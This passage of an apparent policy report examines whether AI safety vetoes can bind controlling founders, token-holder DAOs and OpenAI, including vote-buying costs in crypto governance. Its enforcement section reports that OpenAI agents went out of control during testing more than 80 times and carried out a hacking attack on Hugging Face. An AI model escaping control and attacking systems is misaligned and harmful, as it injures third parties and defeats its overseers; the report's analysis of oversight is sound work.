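| Publishing results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Oversight of data use in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

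The estimates come from Mr. CorpGov's newsletter *Meta AGM Results* (2026) and assume that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against each proposal. For the proposal on equal voting rights, the percentages imply roughly 1.3 billion votes for and 3.6 billion against. Excluding Zuckerberg's 3.4 billion votes, about 0.2 billion were against. The assumption is plausible because equal voting rights would have ended his control.

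Even a majority vote for the proposal would not have forced Meta to act. The proposal asked the board to "take all practicable steps" toward giving each share an equal vote, and recommended phasing out unequal voting within seven years or another period the board could justify, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

Outside shareholders clearly want more power, but the results give little reason to expect them to use it to restrain AI. Both proposals would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, with about two-thirds of the remaining votes against the one on AI data and nearly four-fifths against the one on chatbots. Investors might vote differently on stopping a dangerous model, which neither proposal addressed.

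Zuckerberg's influence is easier to see in the election of directors. By the newsletter's estimate, only 44.6% of other shareholders' votes supported John Elkann, who had attended fewer than three-quarters of his board and committee meetings. With Zuckerberg's votes, Elkann won 82.7% of the total. Zuckerberg could also remove a director whom almost every other shareholder supported.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, the company should not release a model that poses a high risk, and should stop developing one that poses a critical risk, unless it can reduce the danger sufficiently. Senior leaders decide after researchers and other reviewers assess the model. Those leaders can stop a release, but they report to Zuckerberg, who can overrule or replace them.

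### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public that June. Musk had about 85% of the votes before the offering, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). SpaceX expected his share to fall to 82.3% if the banks managing the sale bought all the extra shares on offer, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The banks bought all of them, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

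Musk's power comes mainly from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Their holders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a nine-member board. All shareholders vote on the other directors. Musk has a majority in both votes, so he can choose the whole board.

SpaceX's charter lets only Class B holders remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Boards can usually dismiss a chief executive, and Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this restriction "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors therefore lack the power that OpenAI's directors used in 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, although that dismissal did not last.

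Because Musk controls the election of directors, Nasdaq does not require SpaceX to have a mostly independent board, or fully independent committees for nominating directors and setting pay. SpaceX said it would use some of these exemptions. It could still appoint independent directors, but they would depend on Musk for their seats.

Texas law gives Musk further protection. Whitehead traced SpaceX's move there to a Delaware ruling that cancelled Musk's Tesla pay package because Tesla's board was not independent enough. That ruling was later overturned. SpaceX's bylaws now require shareholders to hold 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, before they can sue on the company's behalf. A federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, but SpaceX acknowledged that further challenges are possible.

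SpaceX shareholders also need 3% of the voting shares to submit most proposals, and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Meta's shareholders could put AI proposals to a vote and lose, but at SpaceX such proposals may never reach a meeting, so the public may not learn how many investors would have supported them.

Before joining SpaceX, xAI gave up a legal commitment to the public. Musk founded the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of its public impact and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI dropped its benefit corporation status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

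The status would not have let anyone veto a Grok release, so losing it did not remove a binding safeguard. But the assessments could have shown outsiders how xAI weighed its commercial interests against public harm. The company's own risk framework, published in August 2025, covers misuse and loss of control and makes designated employees responsible for particular risks. xAI's management can change the framework, as Google's and Meta's can change theirs.

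### Why a safety council cannot bind the controller

The five tests for a binding veto give similar results at all three companies. The table is based on the 2025 frameworks.

| Test | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General release of models with listed dangerous capabilities | Release of high-risk models, and development of critical-risk ones | Misuse and loss of control |
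| Notice | Reviewers get a safety case before general release | Senior leaders get a risk assessment before release | Depends on the employees responsible for each risk |
| Membership | Google chooses the reviewers | Managers under Zuckerberg decide | Managers under Musk decide |
| Durability | Google can rewrite the framework | Meta can rewrite the framework | SpaceX can rewrite the framework |
| Enforcement | Alphabet's management and board | A board that Zuckerberg elects | A board that Musk elects and that cannot dismiss him |

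A better-drafted framework could improve scope and notice by requiring the council's approval for internal use as well as public release, and by giving the council all results from model testing. But the other three tests depend on who controls the company. If Meta's reviewers refused to approve a model, Zuckerberg could overrule them as chief executive. If independent directors tried to stop him, he could replace them as controlling shareholder, as the 60% investor did in the earlier Delaware example.

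Directors who meet stock exchange independence rules may still need the controller's votes to stay on the board. The rules mainly ensure that directors lack certain financial, employment and family ties to the company or its managers.

A controller could accept a binding limit by putting a safety veto in the charter and giving an independent trust the power to block its repeal. Anthropic's founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote, accepted a weaker limit by letting a trust elect most of the board. SpaceX's charter would have to spell out the trust's rights, because it removes most of the separate class votes that Texas law would otherwise provide. Musk has enough votes to block an amendment adding those rights, so nobody could impose it on him.

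The veto would also need to cover Musk's other businesses. SpaceX's charter allows him to own companies that compete with it, and SpaceX is working with Tesla on an AI project called Macrohard. If the veto applied only to models that SpaceX releases, Musk might be able to develop and release a similar model through another company.

### What councils and directors can still do

A safety council can refuse to approve a release, so a founder or parent company that wants to go ahead must take responsibility for overruling it. At Google, for example, managers who wanted to release a model after reviewers rejected its safety case would have to persuade the reviewers, change the framework or violate it. Each option takes time and involves more people, some of whom might object. A founder who does not want a public argument may delay the model instead.

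Members can also put their objections in writing, which cannot stop a release but can make it more expensive for the company. A memo warning that a model could help attack hospital computers would make it hard for the company to claim later that nobody foresaw the danger. SpaceX's 3% rule limits shareholder lawsuits on the company's behalf, but it would not prevent a hospital from suing over its own losses. A regulator might also be able to demand the memo.

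Directors can resign as a last resort. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company generally has to disclose the disagreement publicly within four business days, even if management would prefer to keep it private.

The researcher Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in 2026 after trying and failing to stop an agreement that let the US Department of War use Google's models. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the terms allow almost any use, including autonomous weapons, even though Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on condition that this would not happen. The original contract has never been published, so outsiders cannot check whether the condition was binding or had lapsed. Either way, the condition did not stop the agreement.

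Google lost one researcher when Turner left, so it faced far less pressure than OpenAI's board did in 2023, when employees threatened to resign en masse.

### Can a founder's control protect safety?

The case for founder control is that it can protect managers who make expensive safety decisions from investors who may punish them. Suppose Meta delays a model by six months for safety reasons, and its market value falls by $100 billion. An activist investor could campaign to replace the directors and get the model released if Meta had no controlling shareholder, but Zuckerberg could ignore such a campaign. He would lose about $13 billion himself but keep control of the company.

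This protection is useful only in fairly extreme cases, because courts seldom interfere with directors who delay a product for a considered reason. But directors who expect to lose their seats may give in long before anyone sues. Whitehead, who mostly criticizes founder control, acknowledged that short-term market pressure was one reason for it, and noted that most banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met, on paper, the criteria for good governance.

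A founder's financial incentives can work against caution. SpaceX's filing implies that Musk owned about 46% of its shares after the listing, not counting options, so a delay that reduced the company's value by $100 billion would cost him about $46 billion. He is harder to remove than almost any other chief executive, but he would also lose far more than most from a costly delay. His stake gives him a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin SpaceX, but less reason to worry about harm that falls mainly on other people.

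In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse by several months to work on safety and security, and argued that every laboratory could control its own pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If his account is right, a founder-led company gave up months of use and revenue for caution's sake without an outside body ordering it to.

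The evidence is thin, however. It comes from Zuckerberg himself, during a public debate about whether AI companies should slow down together. His post did not give the original launch date, the problems Meta found or the cost of the delay. Reports also differ on what Muse is, with ETV Bharat calling it an AI model and Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo"* (2026) calling it a personal AI agent. Outsiders also cannot tell how much of the delay was due to safety, since a launch can slip for several reasons at once.

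Zuckerberg also did not mention any investor who wanted Muse released sooner. The delay shows at most that a founder with 61% of the votes can choose caution, not that he needed those votes to do so. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, although Altman has no comparable control over its shareholders' votes. A better test would be a case where investors openly opposed a safety delay and a founder used a voting majority to overrule them.

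Zuckerberg's argument relies more on incentives than on founder control. He thinks people will reject AI agents that do not do what they want, and that companies will be careful because they may have to pay for the harm their models cause. Both incentives also exist at companies without a controlling founder. They are weakest in the worst cases, since a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and victims may not be able to prove which model was responsible.

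A founder can also keep control after their judgment declines. Activists have called for Musk's dismissal at Tesla, but at SpaceX he is nearly impossible to fire without his support, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. His Class B shares can keep their ten votes each after certain transfers within his family, so investors who trust Musk to delay a dangerous model may one day have to rely on an heir instead.

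## Can a safety veto survive when votes are weighted by tokens?

Some AI projects try to avoid having a controlling founder or parent company by giving votes to everyone who holds their crypto token. Under token-weighted voting, each token counts as one vote, and anyone can buy more. A safety veto can survive under this system only if the project's software requires the consent of someone whom the token holders cannot outvote or replace. No known governance document of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance or Bittensor, two AI projects with widely traded tokens, gives a safety body that power.

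### How a token vote works

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. It can also store programs, called smart contracts, that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an organisation whose token holders govern it through such programs. More than 13,000 DAOs existed in 2024, with about $24.5 billion in their treasuries, according to *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (2024).

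Suppose someone wants a DAO to pay a laboratory $5 million to train a new model. A typical vote goes like this:

1. Proposal: A holder with enough tokens, or one who pays a deposit, submits the instructions that the software would carry out.
2. Delegation: Holders who do not want to follow every proposal let someone else cast their votes. They keep their tokens and can take the votes back.
3. Quorum: The result is valid only if enough tokens take part.
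4. Count: The software adds up the tokens on each side, often using a record of who held them when voting opened.
5. Waiting period: An approved proposal waits, often for a few days, so that people can examine it or sell their tokens.
6. Execution: The software makes the payment.

After a company's stockholders vote, people still have to carry out the result, and they may hesitate or consult a lawyer. In a DAO, a program can carry out the result without anyone's further approval. This makes a token vote dangerous if the wrong side wins, but it could also make a safety veto very reliable. If the payment program requires a safety committee's digital signature as well as a majority vote, a majority alone cannot release the money.

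### What token holders do not control

A token vote can directly change only what the software controls, usually the treasury and the protocol (the shared rules the network runs on). A foundation or company typically employs the developers, rents the data centres and may keep the model's weights on its own servers. Its directors can ignore a token vote unless the organisation's legal documents say otherwise.

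If 90% of the votes oppose releasing a model, the software can withhold the laboratory's next payment, but it cannot delete the weights or stop the laboratory from publishing them. Token holders cannot overrule the laboratory's own safety committee when it refuses a release they want, but they can stop funding the laboratory and pay a less cautious one. Whether the committee's veto holds inside the laboratory depends on ordinary corporate law.

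A DAO can narrow this gap by becoming a legal entity, which would let it own model weights and hire staff. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wyoming, Vermont and the Cayman Islands allow this, though no legal definition of a DAO is widely accepted.

### What it costs to win a vote

A hypothetical DAO has 1 billion tokens priced at $0.50 each. Holders of 50 million tokens vote against a proposal to abolish its safety committee. If nobody else votes, an attacker needs just over 50 million tokens to pass the proposal, which would cost about $25 million.

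Borrowing the tokens is much cheaper than buying them. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a one-week loan of $25 million in tokens costs about $48,000. The attacker also has to deposit collateral, perhaps $37 million or more, but gets it back after returning the tokens.

| Change to the example | Votes the attacker needs | Cost to buy | Cost to borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just over 50 million | $25 million | $48,000 for a week |
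| A quorum of 100 million votes in favour | 100 million | $50 million | $96,000 for a week |
| 200 million votes against | Just over 200 million | $100 million | $192,000 for a week |
| Voters must lock their tokens for a year | Just over 50 million | $25 million | $2.5 million for a year |

These figures don't account for how the attacker's buying would raise the price. Pahari and colleagues found that exchanges run by companies such as Binance held, on average, a little over 10% of a DAO's outstanding tokens. If exchanges held 100 million of the example's tokens, the attacker would need to buy half of them, which would push the price up sharply. A founder who already had 30 million would need only 20 million more.

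A quorum helps less if votes on both sides count toward it. With a quorum of 100 million, the 50 million votes against the proposal would meet half of it, and the attacker could win with just over 50 million. The opponents might do better by not voting, though the proposal would then pass unopposed if the attacker gathered 100 million votes.

Higher turnout makes a vote more expensive for an attacker to win, even if the rules stay the same. Locking adds another cost because the attacker has to keep the tokens after the vote. If someone locks $25 million in tokens and then wrecks the project, the tokens may be worth $5 million a year later. The prospect of that loss is a weaker deterrent if the attacker expects to gain more elsewhere, for example by selling a model that the committee had blocked.

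If the charter of a Delaware corporation with 1 billion ordinary shares protected the committee, abolishing it would take far more votes. A charter amendment needs a majority of all outstanding votes, so the investor would need more than 500 million, no matter how few other shareholders voted.

### Who holds the votes

Most tokens are never used to vote, so a small group of holders can decide the outcome. Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries, using data from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power. In 36, holders had to register before voting, and on average only 21% of the outstanding tokens were registered.

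Other studies found similar concentration using different measures. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) found that voters who each had more than 5% of the votes on a proposal together controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found Gini coefficients for voting power above 0.94 in all five large protocols it examined. The coefficient runs from 0 if everyone has equal power to nearly 1 if one account has all of it.

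Gini coefficients this high partly reflect thousands of accounts with almost nothing in them. Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people, since one person can have many accounts and an exchange's account can hold tokens for thousands of customers. Exchange accounts are a risk in themselves because the exchange could vote with its customers' tokens. Binance is the largest holder of the voting token of Lido, a service for earning interest on the cryptocurrency ether, and Pahari and colleagues thought it could guarantee the outcome of Lido's votes if it voted with those tokens.

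Some rules that protect a DAO from outsiders also concentrate power among insiders. None of the DAOs in the study that required voters to lock their tokens had suffered an attack by someone who bought votes. But many holders dislike locking their tokens for years, so they hand them to an intermediary that locks them, collects the income and casts the votes. One intermediary, Convex, had 53% of the votes in Curve, a large currency-trading protocol. An attacker who controlled Convex could therefore control Curve without buying any Curve tokens.

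Delegation had a milder effect. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the ten largest delegates held at least five percentage points more of the voting power than the ten largest direct voters. In roughly 40% of the DAOs with delegation, it made almost no difference.

### Two votes that attackers won or nearly won

Beanstalk, a project that tried to keep its currency worth $1, lost about $182 million in a single transaction on 17 April 2022. A day earlier, the attacker had submitted two proposals, one to send the project's assets to the attacker's account and another offering a donation to Ukraine. Beanstalk's emergency rule let two-thirds of the votes execute a proposal once it was 24 hours old.

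The attacker got those votes with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. If the borrower cannot repay, the software cancels the whole transaction, so the lender needs no collateral. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion and deposited it in Beanstalk to gain more than two-thirds of the votes. The attacker then passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan, making a profit of roughly $80 million.

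No opponent could respond, because the vote and the theft happened in the same transaction. Counting votes from a record made before that transaction would have defeated the flash loan, since the attacker had almost no votes until then. This method would not stop someone who borrowed or bought tokens before the record was made, as the dispute at Compound showed two years later.

Compound is a lending protocol whose token is called COMP. A large holder known only as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which wanted part of Compound's treasury for an investment product it had designed. In May 2024 the group asked for 92,000 COMP and lost, partly because voters saw too few safeguards, according to CryptoSlate's *Compound Finance faces scrutiny over $24 million treasury allocation*. A second proposal also failed. The third, Proposal 289, asked for 499,000 COMP, which was worth about $24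 million and made up 5% of the total supply.

Voting ran from 25 to 28 July, and the proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections*. Only 57 accounts took part, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. The losing side was 48,555 votes short, and that many tokens would have cost about $2.3 million at the time.

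Compound's members disagreed about whether this was an attack. Critics accused the group of buying many tokens to take money from the treasury. But Humpy used the voting rules as written, and the product was supposed to earn a return for COMP holders. CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) reports that COMP's price fell 6.7% after the vote, which suggests many traders doubted the benefits.

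Humpy had already won the vote, but the waiting period gave opponents time to negotiate a deal that kept the tokens in the treasury. Humpy cancelled the proposal, and Compound's side offered a new product that would pay people for locking up their COMP, as described in The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote*.

A safety committee under token voting would face the same problem with repeated proposals. In May and again in early July, it might defeat a plan to abolish it, then lose in late July because a few supporters were on holiday. A rule that bars similar proposals for a year after a defeat would help, as long as a majority could not repeal the rule first.

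### What token holders decide at the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance in 2024. Fetch.ai builds software agents, SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services and researches AGI, and Ocean Protocol worked on sharing data. The alliance uses Fetch.ai's token, FET. CUDOS, a computing network, joined after community votes in September 2024.

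FET holders can vote on changes to the rules and software of Fetch.ai's blockchain if they lock their tokens in support of one of the computers that run it. The *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing*, compiled by the crypto data company Blockworks, describes a five-day vote. A proposal passes if more than half of the votes are in favour and fewer than a third are "NoWithVeto", a stronger form of no. The count leaves out abstentions.

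If 100 million votes are cast and 34 million are NoWithVeto, the proposal fails even if all the others are in favour. A majority probably could not abolish this veto if the same minority objected, because the change would need a vote under the existing rule. But whoever has a third of the votes that day holds the veto, and could use it either to save a safety committee or to stop the project from creating one.

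The vote also does not extend to the companies and foundations behind the alliance. Blockworks found no public document that gives FET holders a right to direct those organisations, or that shows whether the DAO owns any software or trademarks. Four of the six listed directors of the Fetch.ai Foundation are executives at Fetch.ai, including its founder, Humayun Sheikh. If the company wanted to release a dangerous version of its ASI:One model, the foundation's other two directors and the token holders would have no known power to stop it.

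Ocean's departure showed that the tokens did little to keep the members together. Its foundation withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance on 9 October 2025. The Fetch.ai side has since sued, alleging that Ocean misled token holders about who controlled a large reserve of tokens intended for the community. Ocean denies wrongdoing. The case was still pending in federal court in New York when Blockworks compiled its filing. The outcome may affect which decisions belong to the alliance and which belong to Fetch.ai's blockchain.

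Anyone with the right digital keys can act without a vote. In September 2026, a thief used keys from the alliance's systems to create tokens of four projects and made about $2.25 million, according to *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026). A safety committee whose veto depends on a digital signature would need to carefully guard both its own keys and those that control the software enforcing the veto.

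### Three keys at Bittensor

Bittensor is a network that pays people to produce AI services. It consists of many subnets, each of which rewards a particular task. People who stake, or commit, Bittensor's token, TAO, to a subnet influence how much newly created TAO goes there. They can therefore move money away from a subnet they consider dangerous, but they have no vote on the network's rules.

Bittensor's *Governance* page says "There is no on-chain voting today." A group called the Triumvirate controls upgrades with three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, and any two can approve an upgrade. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, the key holders are employees of the foundation, which has not disclosed their names. The Rao Foundation, where co-founder Jacob Steeves works, develops the core software and runs the computers that approve transactions.

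Bittensor used to describe a second check, a Senate filled by the largest stakers' representatives. According to its earlier documentation, a malicious actor would have to control a majority of Senate seats as well as compromise a member of the Triumvirate. Developers have since removed the Senate's code, and two keys are now enough to change the software.

A replacement is in development, and Steeves published a roadmap in June 2026 that aims for full decentralisation by about December 2027. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) sets out two stages:

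1. A selected group of up to 20 people can make proposals. At least two of the three Triumvirate members must approve a proposal within seven days.
2. Up to 32 reviewers then have at least 24 hours to object, and up to two days as objections accumulate. Half of the seats go to the largest stakers and half to owners of leading subnets.

If 32 different people fill all 32 seats, 17 votes cancel a proposal, and 24 votes in favour put it into effect almost at once. If the seat holders do nothing, the proposal takes effect.

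The reviewers would have a binding veto over the Triumvirate. A proposal to abolish the review stage would also have to pass review, so 17 reviewers could block it. Borrowing tokens for a week would not win a seat, because the plan averages each staker's holdings over time and requires a qualifying period of about 30 days.

They would make a poor safety body, though. Most would have large sums invested in the network, they would have no instruction under the plan to consider public safety, and two days is too short for serious tests of a new system. The veto also covers changes to the blockchain, not the models, which independent participants build in the subnets. The Triumvirate can pause the whole blockchain, which would stop the payments, but a participant who had already downloaded a model's weights would still have them.

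### Can token holders vote the safeguards away?

Projects outside AI have tried several ways to protect themselves from a hostile majority. Each could in principle protect a safety veto too.

| Safeguard | What it does | How token holders could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency council | Cancels a harmful proposal or pauses the software | Replace its members or vote to abolish it, unless it can cancel that vote |
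| Second house | Vetoes certain decisions of the token holders | Only with the second house's consent, if the rules require it |
| Dual governance | Lets the project's users delay a decision and withdraw their money | Vote to abolish it, after users have had time to leave |
| Waiting period | Gives people time to respond | Vote to shorten it, after one last wait |
| Non-transferable votes | Prevent anyone from buying votes openly | Change the rules, if transferable tokens control them |

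An emergency council's strength depends mostly on how its members get their seats. At Arbitrum, a network that speeds up transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, token holders elect the 12 members of a Security Council, six at a time. Emergency action needs nine members' signatures. An attacker who won a single election could fill six seats, and the other six members could then take no emergency action without signatures from three of the newcomers.

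A council that can cancel every proposal, including one to abolish it, is much safer from the voters but hard for anyone to correct. The Ethereum Name Service, which provides readable names for crypto accounts, addressed this in 2024 by making its council's power to cancel proposals expire after two years. A safety committee's veto could have a similar limit, with someone other than the token holders deciding whether to renew it.

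Some networks also require approval after a successful vote. In 2026, NEAR's token holders backed a plan to create new tokens more slowly, but a Security Council still had to ratify it and the operators who run the network's computers had to adopt it (Brooks, 2026, *NEAR Governance Approves 24-Month Path to 1.6% Issuance*). The operators also have a veto, because a new rule has no effect until they install it.

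Optimism, another Ethereum network, has a second house, the Citizens' House, which can veto software upgrades that token holders approve. Its original design gave each citizen one vote that nobody could buy. This arrangement is the closest of the five to a class vote in a Delaware charter, because a majority in one group cannot decide for the other. However, the Optimism Foundation has had a large part in deciding who counts as a citizen. The foundation and a security council have also held the keys used to install upgrades, so the veto depends on their willingness to respect it.

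Lido's dual governance, introduced in 2025, lets users who have deposited ether object to decisions, even if they own none of Lido's voting tokens. If users with 1% of the deposits object, the software delays the decision. If objections reach 10%, the decision has to wait until the objectors have withdrawn their ether. Token holders can eventually carry out the decision, but they may lose many of their customers first.

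This works for money because unhappy users can move it elsewhere. Potential victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack have no deposit to withdraw, and leaving the project would not protect them. An AI project could still use the first half of Lido's design, for example by letting independent researchers trigger a delay of several months.

Non-transferable votes pose a similar difficulty to citizenship, because a project must check that each voter is a real person who has not registered twice. Goldfinch, a lending project in Pahari and colleagues' study, verified voters' identities, and only 0.43% of its outstanding tokens were registered to vote. Someone could also still secretly bribe a voter to vote a certain way, even though the vote itself can't be transferred.

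The most durable design would be a smart contract that requires a safety committee's signature and has no function for changing that requirement, so even someone who held every token could not remove it. Token holders might still get around it by moving the treasury to a new contract, much as a company can move a model to a subsidiary, so the signature would have to cover transfers as well. If the committee then lost its keys or its members died, the money would stay locked forever.

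### The case for token voting

Supporters of token voting want to keep a single owner from controlling powerful technology. Elon Musk can choose SpaceX's whole board, but in a DAO whose tokens are widely spread, users and developers in many countries can propose changes without having to persuade one founder. Many DAOs fall well short of this, given the measured concentration of tokens. Still, a large holder's power can shrink if that person sells, whereas Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares the company issues.

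A more practical advantage of DAOs is that anyone can read their proposals and see how each account voted, whereas OpenAI has not disclosed which models its safety committee delayed. This openness has stopped at least one attack. At Indexed Finance, an investment project, a prominent member raised the alarm about a proposal that would have taken money from the treasury, and enough holders voted against it at the last minute to defeat it. A waiting period makes such scrutiny more useful because people can examine the exact code before it runs.

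People who worry about safety can buy votes too. In the example with 1 billion tokens, a charity could match the opponents' 50 million votes for $25 million, without permission from a founder or a board. But it would have to hold those tokens for years and vote every time, while an attacker could borrow tokens just for the week of a decisive vote.

Dissatisfied members can also leave and start a competing network if the software is open source, as Bittensor's is, because anyone may copy the code. This limits what the three key holders can impose on everyone else. It also limits a safety veto, since developers who dislike the veto can remove it from their copy.

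## Who can enforce a safety veto when the company disregards it?

If OpenAI's for-profit company ignores the safety committee, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take the nonprofit to court. No public official has the same role for Anthropic, so enforcement there depends mainly on the trustees and stockholders. People outside either company usually cannot sue to enforce a veto, and none of the main AI safety laws requires a developer to have one.

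Whoever enforces the veto would have to act quickly, because a company could release a model on Monday that the committee rejected on Friday. A court can order a temporary halt within days, but only if someone with the right to sue finds out that the company ignored the veto and asks for one.

### What attorneys general can demand from OpenAI

California can supervise OpenAI because a charity controls it. The California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum cites a state law that makes the office primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets, even when the nonprofit is from another state. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

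The memorandum gives California several ways to learn what OpenAI is doing:

- Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the state twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter or more often if needed.
- The Foundation must give notice before any material change to the safety committee's authority.
- It must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights at OpenAI. The notice does not count until it contains all the material facts.
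- California can hire experts to review those transactions and send the Foundation the bill.

None of these terms expressly requires OpenAI to tell the state that the committee refused a release or that the company went ahead anyway. The state might learn of it at a quarterly meeting, as much as three months after the release. OpenAI has to pay for the state's experts only on transactions that need 21 days' notice, so California would have to pay for specialists to examine a disputed model. The fastest warning would probably come from a committee member who called the attorney general's office.

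The memorandum is between California's attorney general and the nonprofit Foundation, and the company is not a party in its own right. The attorney general would therefore probably sue the Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court for breaking its promise that the committee can halt releases. The attorney general could ask the court to make the Foundation enforce its contract with the company. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach.

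California could also challenge the restructuring. It agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, and it reserved all its rights. But a court would hesitate to reverse the restructuring after investors had relied on it for a year, and would look for a milder remedy first.

An attorney general can also decide not to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI even though the state has a large financial stake in the AI industry. The industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, this funding helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

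### What the states have done since the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after the July attack and served a subpoena at the end of September. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. Delaware served its own subpoena a year after approving the company's restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

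Fifteen other states wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The last demand resembles a safety veto, but the letter is not a court order, so OpenAI could refuse and wait to be sued.

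On 16 November, California sued the company and the Foundation. The state claims that OpenAI broke its Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

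California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Courts can count violations differently, such as by the number of people a company misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

A court order to change the company's practices would matter more. The suit could force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The safety committee could arguably have required the same measures in June, but a court can hold the company in contempt if it disobeys.

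In a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on the allegations when California filed.

The case may not clarify the committee's powers, because both claims rest on laws that apply to ordinary businesses. California could have brought much the same case against a developer with no safety committee. The investigation also shows the limits of a subpoena. Four months after the attack, Bonta's office said OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about such incidents.

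A lawsuit by Florida against OpenAI alleges that safety staff asked for more time to test GPT-4o and that Sam Altman "personally overruled them", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Even if this is true, the staff had no veto, so Florida can't ask a court to enforce their objection. It can use the episode as evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger.

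### Why the public usually cannot sue

Courts generally let only the attorney general, the charity's own directors and a few people with a special interest, such as a donor who kept rights over a gift, sue a charity over its mission. If every beneficiary could sue, the OpenAI Foundation could face lawsuits from any of eight billion people, many with opposite ideas of what benefits humanity. The restriction protects charities from endless litigation, but a breach may go unpunished if an attorney general is busy or unwilling to act.

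Others can ask the attorney general to act. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, more than once to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. The attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue in the state's name, but keeps control of the case.

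People harmed by a model can sue over their own losses. Hugging Face, for instance, could claim damages for the attack without knowing what the safety committee had decided. Such claims give a company a reason to listen to its committee, but they normally come after the harm.

### Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk came closer than any other private citizen to enforcing OpenAI's mission. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had broken it by building a business for private gain. By the trial in spring 2026, his remaining claims were breach of the trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding the breach. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the restructuring and return money to the nonprofit.

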